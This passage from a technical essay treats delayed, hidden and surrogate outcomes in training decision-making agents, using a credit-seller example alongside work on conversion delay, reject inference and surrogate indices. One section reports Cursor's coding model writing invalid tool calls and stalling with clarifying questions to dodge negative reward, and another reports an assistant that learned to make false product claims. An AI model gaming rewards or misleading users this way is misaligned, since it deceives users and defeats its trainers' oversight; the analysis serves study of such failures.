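$$\sum_{i\,\text{seen}}\big[\log p(x_i) + \log\lambda(x_i) - \lambda(x_i)d_i\big] + \sum_{i\,\text{silent}}\log\big[1 - p(x_i) + p(x_i)\exp(-\lambda(x_i)t_i)\big].$$

The two models have separate parameters. Ktena and colleagues explain that the user keeps only the first after training and discards the delay model, which was there so that training wouldn't count a recent lack of response as a definite "no".

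By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent case will still have the event is

$$\frac{p\exp(-\lambda t)}{1 - p + p\exp(-\lambda t)}.$$

For a lenient order during the attack, the chance of default $p$ is 12% at first. Two-thirds of defaults appear after day 20, so an order with no default by then has a $0.08/0.96$, or 8.3%, chance of defaulting. The model therefore treats such an order as a little safer than a new one, whereas the naive method would treat it as paid.

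*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists as the model's first assumption that the true probability of conversion stays fixed over time, which rules out concept drift. The model was built for late labels in a stable world, so it has trouble when conditions change, which is when the seller needs it most. Early in an attack, as with a young loan vintage, an increase in total defaults looks the same as defaults arriving sooner, so the fit has to estimate the delay from older cases. If the attack has also changed the delay, the correction will be wrong until enough time has passed to see the new curve's shape.

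### What later work changed

Researchers have since changed the shape of the delay curve and the point at which a case enters training. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) point out that real delays are often periodic and don't follow an exponential curve. They place evenly spaced points along the time axis and estimate from the data how likely the event is around each one, depending on the ad and the user. Their model predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real data set.

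How much the curve's shape matters depends on the business. An exponential curve that reaches a third on day 20 reaches only 70% on day 60, when the seller in fact knows every outcome. For Ant International's April payments, an exponential curve would have been a fair approximation. Fitted to the 67.2% of fraud reports known by day 30, it predicts 89% by day 60, and the company's figure was 85.3%.

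Chapelle's likelihood is also slow to optimise, which is a problem for a system that has to refit constantly. Safari and colleagues first fit the naive model, which counts every case without a conversion so far as a "no" and therefore underestimates conversions. They then estimate the delays and use them to adjust the naive result.

Ktena and colleagues went further and gave up waiting. Their system at Twitter enters every case as a negative at once, then enters it a second time as a positive if the event happens. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ cases eventually produce $n$ negative records and $np$ positive ones. The share of positives in the data is

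$$b = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A true rate of 12% appears as 10.7%, and the formula converts it back to 12%. The team compared this correction with several others, including Chapelle's. Chapelle's did best with a simple linear model on public data, but with a deep network on Twitter's data it did worse than all three alternatives the team had introduced to the problem. In live tests of the best methods, revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher than with an uncorrected model.

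The formula holds only once the positive copies have arrived. Until then the model trains on too many negatives, and a sudden burst of new cases makes this worse. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses weights to correct for labels that were wrong when the trainer collected them, and proves that the estimate converges on the right answer as data accumulate. The method does not update a label if the event happens later.

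*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines a short wait with later correction. Each click waits for a set time and then enters training with the label it has at that point. If a purchase follows, a positive copy is added. A silent case is weighted by the estimated probability that it is a true negative, which would be 91.7% for the seller's lenient orders at day 20.

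The test used 15.9 million ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo, with models trained on one hour's clicks and tested on the next hour's. Waiting about 15 minutes worked best, although only 35% of purchases were visible by then. Waiting more than an hour significantly hurt performance. The results below use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer.

| Method | AUC on the Criteo data |
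|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | 0.8132 |
| No further training on new data | 0.8307 |
| New data, silent cases counted as negative | 0.8376 |
| Short wait with correction | 0.8402 |
| True labels known at once (not possible in practice) | 0.8450 |

The new method closed about a third of the gap between the naive approach and perfect knowledge. Chapelle's model did worse than no update at all. Yang and colleagues attribute this to trouble getting it to converge under hourly updates, but they were testing a rival to their own method, and another team might have tuned it better. The finding about the wait is more useful here because it shows that when the world moves quickly, partly labelled fresh data can be worth more than fully labelled old data, provided that something corrects the labels.

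In that system, two auxiliary models estimate the correction weights. They learn from data old enough to have reliable labels, for example 30 days old, so the main model trains on recent data but relies on delay estimates that can be a month out of date. This is another case of reward staleness, though a milder one if the delay curve changes more slowly than the outcomes themselves.

The methods above predict an event, but an agent also has to choose actions. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* extends Chapelle's setting to a learner that picks an action each round and may receive its reward later. Another problem arises when the learner's choices affect the delay.

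### How a waiting window rewards late costs

Most businesses avoid the modelling and use a *waiting window*, a fixed time after which they record the outcome as final. An order with no default by the end of the window counts as paid. If $F_a(W)$ is the share of action $a$'s defaults that arrive within a window of $W$ days, the recorded profit per order is

$$k_a\,[\,10 - 100\,d_a F_a(W)\,],$$

which overstates the true profit by

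$$100\,k_a\,d_a\,[1 - F_a(W)].$$

The overstatement is largest for actions whose defaults are both common and late.

Suppose the agent, in calm conditions, can also let customers pay after 75 days. Nobody turns this offer down, but 12% of the customers who take it default, and the true profit is −2.0 per order. With a 60-day window, the recorded profit is 10.0 because no payment has fallen due yet. That is twice what lenient terms earn, so training will move the agent towards the one offer that loses money, at a cost of 7,000 a day compared with lenient terms. Dividing by the visible share of defaults doesn't help, because that share is zero.

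A model that only predicts defaults would make the same error about these orders, but it would not produce more of them. Outcome-based training produces more because it reinforces the actions that score highest, including those whose scores are greatly overstated. The agent can learn to offer the late due date without understanding the window, as long as it sometimes tries that date and gets a good score when it does.

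The seller could start the window on the due date, so that a late due date delays the score without improving it. This works for the example but not for every case. A lender who judges loans by their first year will favour loans with low first-year payments, and feedback collected within an hour of a code edit will miss a fault that appears a month later. A longer window reduces this bias but delays the score further. If actions have different delay curves, the trainer needs a separate curve for each, and a new kind of action has no curve until its first results are complete.

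### Outcomes that never appear

Some outcomes stay hidden however long the seller waits, and the seller will have many of them if the agent can also refuse orders. Tax and colleagues describe this problem in fraud work, where approving a transaction shows both what approval leads to and what blocking would have prevented, but blocking it shows neither.

Drift makes unseen outcomes a bigger problem. If the agent learns to refuse a certain kind of order during an attack, it can keep refusing those orders indefinitely after the attack ends, because it never sees how they would have turned out. If the outcomes were only delayed, they would eventually correct the agent.

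*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) addresses cases where the decisions under study determine which outcomes are seen, and where the people deciding may have acted on information that nobody recorded. Its method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to avoid guessing what refused customers would have done. Suppose two credit officers are assigned orders at random, and one approves 90% while the other approves 70%. To test a model at a 70% approval rate, an evaluator starts with the orders the lenient officer approved, whose outcomes are known, and has the model reject the riskiest until 70% of that officer's original caseload is left. The evaluator then compares the default rate among the remaining orders with the stricter officer's.

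Contraction can't test a model that approves more than the most lenient officer did, and it depends on the random assignment. A company with a single agent has no differences in leniency to use unless it runs several versions at once. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still describes selective labels as the core problem in judging AI systems of this kind, because the evaluation data come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

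### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes of applicants they refused, a practice called *reject inference*. It is hard to check whether this works without outcomes for people the lender would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 loans accepted in the usual way, 18,047 refused applications and 1,967 applications approved at random. Of the loans accepted in the usual way, 39% went at least three months into arrears, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

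Monedo had usually accepted 20–40% of applicants. If its accepted loans were typical, these figures imply that between 73% and 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad. The team trained models that treated the refused applicants in several different ways and tested each model on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans when the lender accepts the 20–40% of applicants the model rates safest.

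| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label a selected few (the team's method) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did worst, even though the label was right for most of them. A model trained this way mainly learns to reproduce the lender's old decisions. The team's own method leaves out refused applicants who are very unlike anyone accepted, or so similar to accepted ones that they would add little. It then labels only those whose outcomes a simple model predicts with high confidence. The gain over ignoring refusals is under two percentage points, and the team calls the potential of reject inference modest.

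Hidden outcomes distorted the testing of models much more than their training. In a simulation, a test on accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. To correct this, the team includes refused applicants in the test, draws provisional labels for them at random according to an earlier model's estimates of their risk, and averages the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in estimating AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. Using loan terms from American statistics, the team estimated that better testing would add $29.27 to the profit on an average loan of $375, and better training would add $2.97. The applicant population in the simulation never changed, so the errors measured there don't include the effects of drift.

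Whether any such repair can work depends on why the labels are missing. If the lender's decisions used only recorded features, then accepted and refused applicants with the same features have the same risk. Statisticians call this *missing at random*, and write it

$$P(\text{accepted}\mid x, y) = P(\text{accepted}\mid x).$$

If a clerk has turned down applicants because of a court judgment that is not in the data, the condition fails, and weighting by recorded features can't fix that. The data don't show whether this has happened. Even when the condition holds, reweighting needs some accepted applicants of every kind, so it can't work for a kind the lender always refuses.

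### Random approvals and what they cost

The direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the orders the agent would otherwise refuse, so their outcomes are pending rather than never seen. Tax and colleagues say such control groups are common in online commerce but expensive in fraud work, because the company knowingly lets some fraud through.

Suppose the agent refuses 50 suspicious orders a day, of which 60% would default, and approving one loses the seller 50 on average. Approving one in ten at random would then cost 250 a day. If the attack ends and the default rate among these orders falls to 5%, each would earn 5, so an agent that still refused them all would forgo 250 a day and never find out. Approving just one a day at random would cost only 50 during the attack and produce 30 results a month, easily enough to tell a default rate of 60% from one of 5%, though each result would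 still arrive 60 days late.

To use these results in training or testing, the trainer has to allow for how rare they are. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each result in inverse proportion to the probability of the decision that produced it. If the old policy $\pi_0$ took action $a_i$ in situation $x_i$ and received reward $R_i$, the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,R_i.$$

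An order that $\pi_0$ approved with probability one in 50 counts 50 times if the new policy $\pi$ would certainly approve it. The method is unbiased as long as $\pi_0$ had some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take, and the seller recorded the correct probabilities. But a single default of 90 on such an order enters the sum as a loss of 4,500, so the estimate swings widely until there are many results. Tax and colleagues call this an open problem. Removing bias almost always adds variance, and the resulting model may do worse than the biased one.

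Weighting is much less reliable when decisions weren't randomised. In the Monedo tests, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the acceptance probabilities afterwards from the data, and evaluation with these weights was overall no more accurate than ignoring refused applicants. Weighting also works poorly for an agent that has almost stopped taking some action. If training has reduced its chance of approving a certain kind of order to one in 10,000, the formula still holds, but the seller will wait years for a result to use in it.

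The seller could also choose which orders to test, favouring those where a mistake would cost little or where the model is least certain. Tax and colleagues suggest methods of this kind from bandit research, but add that the standard guarantees may not carry over, because the seller never learns whether a refused order was fraudulent. The seller must record each order's probability of approval to be able to calculate the weights. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of approval, a fraudster who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through, so the seller should make the random draw once for each customer or card rather than at every attempt.

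Random approvals remove the bias from unseen results only for the period in which they were made. In a changing market, a small control group that the seller keeps running is therefore more useful than a large one from last year.

### When the agent learns to avoid a score

Some outcomes are hidden from a lender as a side effect of decisions it made for other reasons, but an agent trained on outcomes can learn to cause them to be hidden. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described two cases of this in Cursor's coding model, Composer.

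The first involved tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a set format, and an invalid request does nothing. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

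In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

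Both behaviours avoid a score. Suppose a completed task earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, so that an attempt is worth $2s - 1$ on average. A response with no score is effectively worth 0, which beats an attempt whenever $s$ is below one half. Ordinary policy-gradient training is enough to produce the habit if the trainer compares results across tasks. On hard tasks, failed attempts lower the probability of further attempts. The broken call never appears in the data, so it is never penalised, and its probability rises because the probabilities must add up to one.

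A score of 0 can be appropriate. When the seller's agent refuses an order, the seller earns nothing, and refusing a customer who would have cost money is good business. But 0 is too high for a broken tool call, which leaves the user with an unfinished task. A clarifying question falls between these cases because it takes some of the user's time but may prevent a bad edit, so Cursor could not simply count every question as a failure.

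Dropping unscored cases is therefore safe only when the agent can't influence which cases go unscored. FutureWorld excludes unresolved questions, which is safe because a forecast doesn't affect whether a source publishes the result. For the seller's agent, dropping orders with no result after 60 days would be unsafe, because the agent could then avoid being scored on its worst orders by giving them late due dates.

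Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes cheating a greater risk but also harder to sustain. The risk is greater because the agent can exploit any part of the system that collects and processes its feedback. But real users notice when their work isn't done, while in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing else exposes it. Each attempt to cheat real users is in effect a bug report that the company can use to improve the training.

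The two cases support this only in part. Cursor found and fixed both problems, but it discovered the second by monitoring the editing rate, while the reward was encouraging the behaviour. Cursor's account cannot include cheating that the company has not noticed. The argument also depends on users responding within an hour and being harmed by the cheating. Neither condition holds for the seller, because a bad offer takes 60 days to show and a fraudster who receives generous terms has no reason to complain.

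## Using early signals in place of the final outcome

Every correction for pending outcomes needs some of those outcomes to have arrived. An *early signal*, a quickly observed measure used in place of the final outcome, can be available for every order within days. Businesses often call it a proxy, and medical statisticians call it a surrogate. Cursor's rewards are early signals because they use a user's response within the hour in place of the lasting value of an edit.

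Suppose the seller asks for a small first instalment ten days after each order. In calm conditions, 8% of customers on lenient terms miss it. Half of those who miss it go on to default, compared with 1% of those who pay it, so the overall default rate is

$$0.08 \times 0.50 + 0.92 \times 0.01 = 4.9\%,$$

close to the 5% that the seller eventually sees. Now an attack begins on day 100, and the fraudsters don't bother to pay anything. If the rates of 50% and 1% still hold, a total default rate of 12% means that 22% of customers are missing the instalment. On day 110, then, about 220 of the attack's first 1,000 customers fail to pay, where 80 would be normal. The seller can tighten terms that evening, having lost 62,000. Waiting for final outcomes would have cost 372,000.

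### Two conditions for a valid signal

Write $z$ for the signal, $a$ for the action and $y$ for the final outcome. The signal can replace the outcome if two things are true. *Surrogacy* means that once you know the signal, knowing the action as well doesn't change your forecast:

$$P_t(y \mid z, a) = P_t(y \mid z).$$

A *stable link* means that $P_t(y \mid z)$ is the same at every time $t$, so a missed instalment today implies the same risk as a missed instalment last year. Together they let the trainer split the forecast into two parts:

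$$P_t(y \mid a) = \sum_z P_t(z \mid a)\,P(y \mid z).$$

The trainer estimates the first factor from the last few days and the second from old, completed outcomes. So concept drift does no lasting harm if it affects only how often an action leads to each signal. In the attack above, the same order on the same terms became riskier, but the old results remained useful because the trainer used them only to estimate what a missed instalment implies about the final outcome.

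Either condition can fail without the other. If customers who pay the first instalment are riskier on lenient terms than on strict ones, surrogacy fails even when nothing changes over time. The link between the early signal and the final outcome can also change even if the agent always takes the same action.

### What a stable link is worth

A learner with only final rewards pays for the delay again after every change in the world. Vernade and colleagues show how signals avoid this. In their model the learner picks one of $K$ actions, immediately sees one of $S$ possible signals, and receives the reward $D$ rounds later. The chance $p_t(z \mid a)$ of each signal changes abruptly $\Gamma$ times, but the average reward $\theta_z$ that follows signal $z$ never changes. The value of an action is therefore

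$$\rho_t(a) = \sum_z p_t(z \mid a)\,\theta_z.$$

The algorithm estimates $p_t$ from only the last $W$ rounds, and $\theta$ from every reward received so far. It then calculates the highest expected reward each action could have within the estimates' margins of error, and chooses the action with the highest value. This leads it to try actions it has little data on.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret over $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most

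$$W\Gamma + T\sqrt{\frac{KS}{W}} + \sqrt{ST} + S(D+1).$$

The term $W\Gamma$ comes from obsolete data, some of which stays in the window for $W$ rounds after each change. A shorter window reduces this term but increases $T\sqrt{KS/W}$, the error from estimating signal probabilities with only $W$ rounds of data. The term $\sqrt{ST}$ comes from learning the expected reward for each signal. The delay appears only in $S(D+1)$, which accounts for the wait for the first rewards after each signal. Unlike $(\Gamma+1)D$, the corresponding term without signals, this term doesn't grow with the number of changes.

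Signals don't reduce the delay term if the world changes fewer times than there are signals to learn about, because $S(D+1)$ is then no smaller than $(\Gamma+1)D$. Even with the best choice of window, the method's guarantee includes a term that grows with $T^{2/3}$, faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ in the lower bound for learners without signals, so the guarantee can be weaker than that bound when delays are short. Vernade and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm would close that gap. In their simulations, the method lost less than standard learners that ignored the signals.

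Another experiment tested what happens when the link is partly wrong. In a share $\alpha$ of rounds, the signal was random and the reward depended directly on the action. The two actions were worth 0.70 and 0.42 through their signals, and 0.1 and 0.9 through the direct rewards, so the better action changes once $\alpha$ exceeds 26%. At 10% the method matched a learner that ignored signals, and at 30% it failed. When the direct rewards favoured the same action as the signals, the method still learned at 30%, though more slowly. The share of cases that bypass the signal therefore matters less than whether those cases would change which action is better.

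Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, ask which of the two links has to be stable. They compare a learner with the best single action over the whole run, and consider links that follow fixed probabilities and links that an adversary may set as it likes. Up to logarithms, the best achievable regret grows as follows, with $d$ for the delay in rounds:

| Link from signal to outcome | Regret |
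|---|---|
| Arbitrary | $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ |
| Fixed probabilities | $\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,d\})T}$ |

When the link from signal to loss is arbitrary, the rate is the same as with no signals. The proof uses a case in which one action always produces one signal and every other action produces another. The signal then only repeats which kind of action the learner took, so the learner still has to wait for the loss. The stability of the link from action to signal doesn't affect these rates.

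The number of possible signals, $S$, also has to be small compared with the delay, $d$. The team's algorithm replaces a pending loss with an estimate once it has seen $d$ losses after the same signal, and otherwise waits. It waits on at most $2Sd$ rounds, however long the run. For a seller with two signals and 60,000 pending orders, the limit is 240,000 orders, or eight months of trade, though past records could supply most of the evidence. In a simulation with 14 signals and a delay of only four rounds, using signals made the results worse. An agent's whole conversation with a customer would be useless as a signal because almost every conversation is different, so a trainer has to reduce it to a few categories first.

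### Combining several signals

Economists use the same arithmetic to evaluate policies whose effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine a new experiment, which has signals but no final outcomes yet, with older data that has both. The older data doesn't need to record who received the treatment. From it they estimate the *surrogate index*, the expected outcome given the signals and a person's background features $x$:

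$$\mu(z, x) = E[\,Y \mid Z = z,\, X = x\,].$$

The estimated treatment effect is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's. In a linear model, this means multiplying the effect on each signal by that signal's coefficient and adding the results.

The method assumes that treatment in the new experiment was as good as random, given the features. It also assumes surrogacy, a condition drawn from the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 work, and *comparability*, which means that the link between the early signals and the final outcome is the same in both data sets. If one data set is older, that link must have stayed stable over time. These assumptions can't be tested with the data the method uses, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the final outcome. They can be tested once the final outcomes of the new experiment arrive.

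Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four sites. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at the other three. With six quarters of data, their estimates were close to the programme's real long-run effects. Their estimate of the effect on average employment, based on employment in those six quarters, had a standard error 35% smaller than that of direct measurement. All four sites ran the same programme, so this is good evidence that the link between early signals and final outcomes can hold across places, but weaker evidence that it can hold after a change of regime.

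Whether one customer defaults is partly chance, and the index has a smaller error because it replaces that result with an average. For the seller's lenient orders in calm conditions, the standard deviation falls from about 22 to 13 per order, which would cut the standard error by 39%. This gain is real only if the link between the early signals and the final outcome holds. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It warns that confidence intervals from an index can be much too narrow because they leave out the chance that the index's assumptions are false.

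Using several signals can make surrogacy more plausible, since an action may affect the outcome by more than one route. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index built on data from informative advertisements, where clicks often lead to purchases. A clickbait advertisement draws clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

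*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) goes further and uses an index to choose actions. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. With one month of data, the index gave treatment effects indistinguishable from those measured with 18 months of actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues report that the policy trained on the index did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes, but that this comparison had little statistical power.

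### When the signal improves and the outcome gets worse

An action can improve a signal that is correlated with good outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), and showed that it can occur even with signals that meet several accepted statistical definitions of a surrogate.

The best-known case is a trial of heart drugs. Doctors hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths, and the trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch reported that 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. A doctor watching only the heartbeat would have thought the treatment was working.

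The seller's agent could produce a similar result. Suppose it reminds customers the evening before the first instalment is due and raises their credit limits. Missed first instalments fall from 8% to 2%, so the old link between missed instalments and defaults predicts a default rate of 2.0% and a profit of 8.0 per order. But the reminder doesn't make forgetful customers any better able to repay, and the higher limits lead some of them to overspend. If defaults rise to 7%, the true profit is 3.0 per order, down from 5.0.

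Here the instalment mostly reflected the kind of customer, and the agent changed the payment but not the customer. The kind of customer is a hidden common cause, which statisticians call a confounder. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that confounders can make early signals misleading even when the treatment affects the final outcome only through those signals, and gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for unmeasured confounders. It is usually safer to estimate the link between early signals and the final outcome from an experiment. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month test of advertising on the radio service Pandora, in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and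 sometimes had the wrong sign.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- better signals go with better outcomes under each action;
- the new action shifts the signals upwards, or at least not downwards;
- among cases with the same signal, the new action leads to outcomes at least as good as the old one.

The last of these is weaker than surrogacy because it allows the action to have benefits that the signal misses, as long as the action has no hidden harm. That is enough for a seller who only needs to know which terms are better, but the seller still has to check that the condition holds in the current regime. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the signal must stay positively aligned with the effect on individuals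 across a chosen range of possible shifts. A new kind of fraud could fall outside any range chosen beforehand.

Most of the workshop participants thought early signals rarely reverse in practice. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the exceptions can take a long time to show. When Facebook weakened its penalties for clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

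I would not expect a 95% agreement rate to hold for an agent trained on the signal.

The 95% figure covers changes that people proposed for other reasons, whereas training selects whatever raises the signal, including the exceptions. One workshop participant used the term "metric gaming" for a human version of this, in which a team finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 and starts sending users a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise the 7-day figure in a way that did not occur in the old data.

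### When fraudsters pay the first instalment

Return to the attack, but suppose the fraudsters have learned that a missed instalment attracts attention. They now pay it, and default on the rest. The missed share stays at 8%, so the old link still predicts

$$0.08 \times 0.50 + 0.92 \times 0.01 = 4.9\%,$$

while the true default rate is 12%. If half of those who miss the instalment still default, the rate among those who pay it has risen from 1% to 8.7%.

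On lenient terms, the signal implies a profit of 5.1 per order, but the actual figure is −2.0. If 2% of customers on strict terms miss the instalment, as in calm conditions, strict terms appear to earn 4.8. Lenient terms therefore look more profitable until final outcomes start to arrive on day 160, and the seller loses the full 372,000, the same as it would without the signal.

Estimating the link from all past data then makes the loss larger. Let $q$ be the estimated default rate among customers who pay the first instalment, and suppose the trainer uses the same link for both kinds of terms. Lenient terms appear to earn $6 - 92q$ and strict terms $5.4 - 58.8q$, so strict terms look better only once $q$ passes 1.8%. If the trainer averages the new results with a year of calm ones, reaching that threshold takes another 43 days and costs about 265,000 more. A trainer who used only recent results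 would notice the change within a day of the first outcomes, but would still lose money for the full delay every time the link changed.

The attack also breaks surrogacy, because paying the instalment now predicts a different default rate depending on which terms the agent offered. Among customers who pay it, about 2.0% default under strict terms, where the overall default rate is now 3%, and 8.7% default under lenient terms.

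Fraudsters can do this because the first instalment is small compared with the price of the goods. A signal is harder to fake when faking it costs nearly as much as the fraudster would gain. Requiring a large first payment would achieve this, but it would also put off honest customers.

An early signal can stop predicting the final outcome even without fraud. If a lender lets borrowers pause their payments, those who do can't miss one, however bad their finances are. This could explain the fall in American delinquency during the pandemic, but the figures from Adams and colleagues don't separate the effect of paused payments from a real, temporary improvement in borrowers' finances.

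### Ratings before and after the consequences

Chat assistants often learn from an even earlier signal, the rating a person gives at the end of a conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing evaluators the consequences before they give a rating. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the customer does next and how it turns out.

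In the main test, an assistant helped a customer choose among three products. Only the assistant could see a table of their features. The customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and chose one product or none. A second, larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked the better conversation in each pair. In one version it judged immediately, and in the other it first received some information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. Each version supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

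The team scored the real value to the customer as 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid. The results are for a small model, Llama-2-7b, trained with an online method and tested on new cases. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Evaluator's judgement | Average rating | Real value to the customer |
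|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |

No outcome is worth less than −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Training on immediate ratings had taught the assistant to please customers. In one example, it claimed that two of three products had 8K screens, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

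Of the two conditions, surrogacy had failed. A rating of 5 after an honest conversation means something different from a rating of 5 after a false promise, and training favoured the false promise. The simulated consequences help because the assistant's words can't change them. They needn't be very accurate, since the real value was still 0.12 when the small model simulated its own consequences.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a different model, Llama-3-8b, on 200 people. One version was trained on immediate judgements and the other with hindsight. Their immediate ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. After people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. With the immediate version, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% with the hindsight version. The participants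 were real people, but their purchases and the consequences were part of the experiment.

This is strong evidence against using immediate ratings as a reward, at least where customers can't check what the assistant tells them. But the simulated consequences arrived at once and the product table never changed, so the study did not test late feedback in a changing world. A seller who simulated repayment with a model fitted to calm conditions would get the same 4.9% prediction as before.

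### Final outcomes or scores for each step

A trainer can also score the agent's work directly. A step-by-step reward scores each action as it happens, and a rubric reward scores the work against a written list of criteria, often with another model as the judge. For the seller, the list might include checking the delivery address and reading the customer's payment history.

Such scores arrive immediately and are available for refused orders too. They also distinguish good work from luck. In calm conditions, 95% of lenient orders end in repayment, so an agent rewarded only for repayment nearly always gets the same reward whether or not it checks the address. The scores are even more useful over long tasks, where final rewards are sparse.

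The advantage of training on final outcomes is that nobody has to know in advance what matters. A rubric records what its writer believed about good work. If fraudsters start using real addresses, the address check becomes useless, but the agent would still get full marks for doing it. A judge can also reward an agent for appearing to do a check, as the immediate evaluators in *RLHS* rewarded recommendations for appearing good. A daily proxy also failed in Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation.

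An early score is more reliable when it checks a fact than when it forecasts an outcome. Comparing the assistant's claims with the product table would have exposed the false 8K screens immediately, without simulation, because the claims were already true or false. No rubric can check repayment in advance. It is therefore sensible to use step scores for work that someone can check at the time, and final outcomes to find out whether that work still leads to good results. If the two disagree, the rubric is probably out of date, or the agent has learned to satisfy it without doing the work.

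### Choosing, combining and re-checking signals

The following procedure uses the seller's numbers, but most of it would apply to any agent with late outcomes.

1. List the events between the action and the outcome, with the date on which each becomes visible. For each one, ask whether the customer or the agent could change it cheaply without changing the outcome. A reminder can change a first instalment in this way, so the seller shouldn't reward the agent for that instalment if the agent can send reminders.

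2. Start with the early version of the outcome itself, such as defaults already visible at day 20. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate indices often struggle to beat this, and that people stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved. It works less well for rare events and for new products.

3. Check surrogacy on completed orders, with terms assigned at random. Among customers who paid the first instalment, compare defaults under lenient and strict terms. About 1,200 such customers on each side are enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, which is less than a week's trade for the seller.

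4. Check the link over time. Estimate it from one period and predict the completed outcomes of a later one, if possible across a known change of regime. An average over several years can hide the one month in which the link failed.

5. Add another signal only if it improves decisions on completed experiments. Estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have that many. The experiments should also resemble the planned change, since a link learned from notifications may not apply to rankings. Chance differences between groups can move the signal and the outcome together and create a false link, so it helps to split each experiment in two and measure the signal in one half and the outcome in the other.

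6. Keep a small random group on each kind of terms and compare its final outcomes with what the signal predicted. If the prediction is 4.9% and the truth is 12%, about 40 completed lenient orders will show the difference, though only after 60 days. The defaults that surface early give a faster check. If a third are visible by day 20, the seller would expect about 3 among a day's 920 customers who paid the first instalment, and would see about 27 during the attack. That would reveal the broken link on day 120 and limit the loss to 124,000.

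7. Decide beforehand what the agent will do when a check fails. For the seller that means switching to strict terms, which cost only 200 a day if the alarm is false, and keeping them until completed outcomes support a new link.

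## Updating the agent from old outcomes

When a final outcome arrives, the trainer has to match it to the stored work that produced it and use it to update the weights. The agent has usually changed since it did that work, and the world may have changed too. Trainers can correct quite well for changes in the agent, but when the world has changed, they mostly have to decide how much to trust old results.

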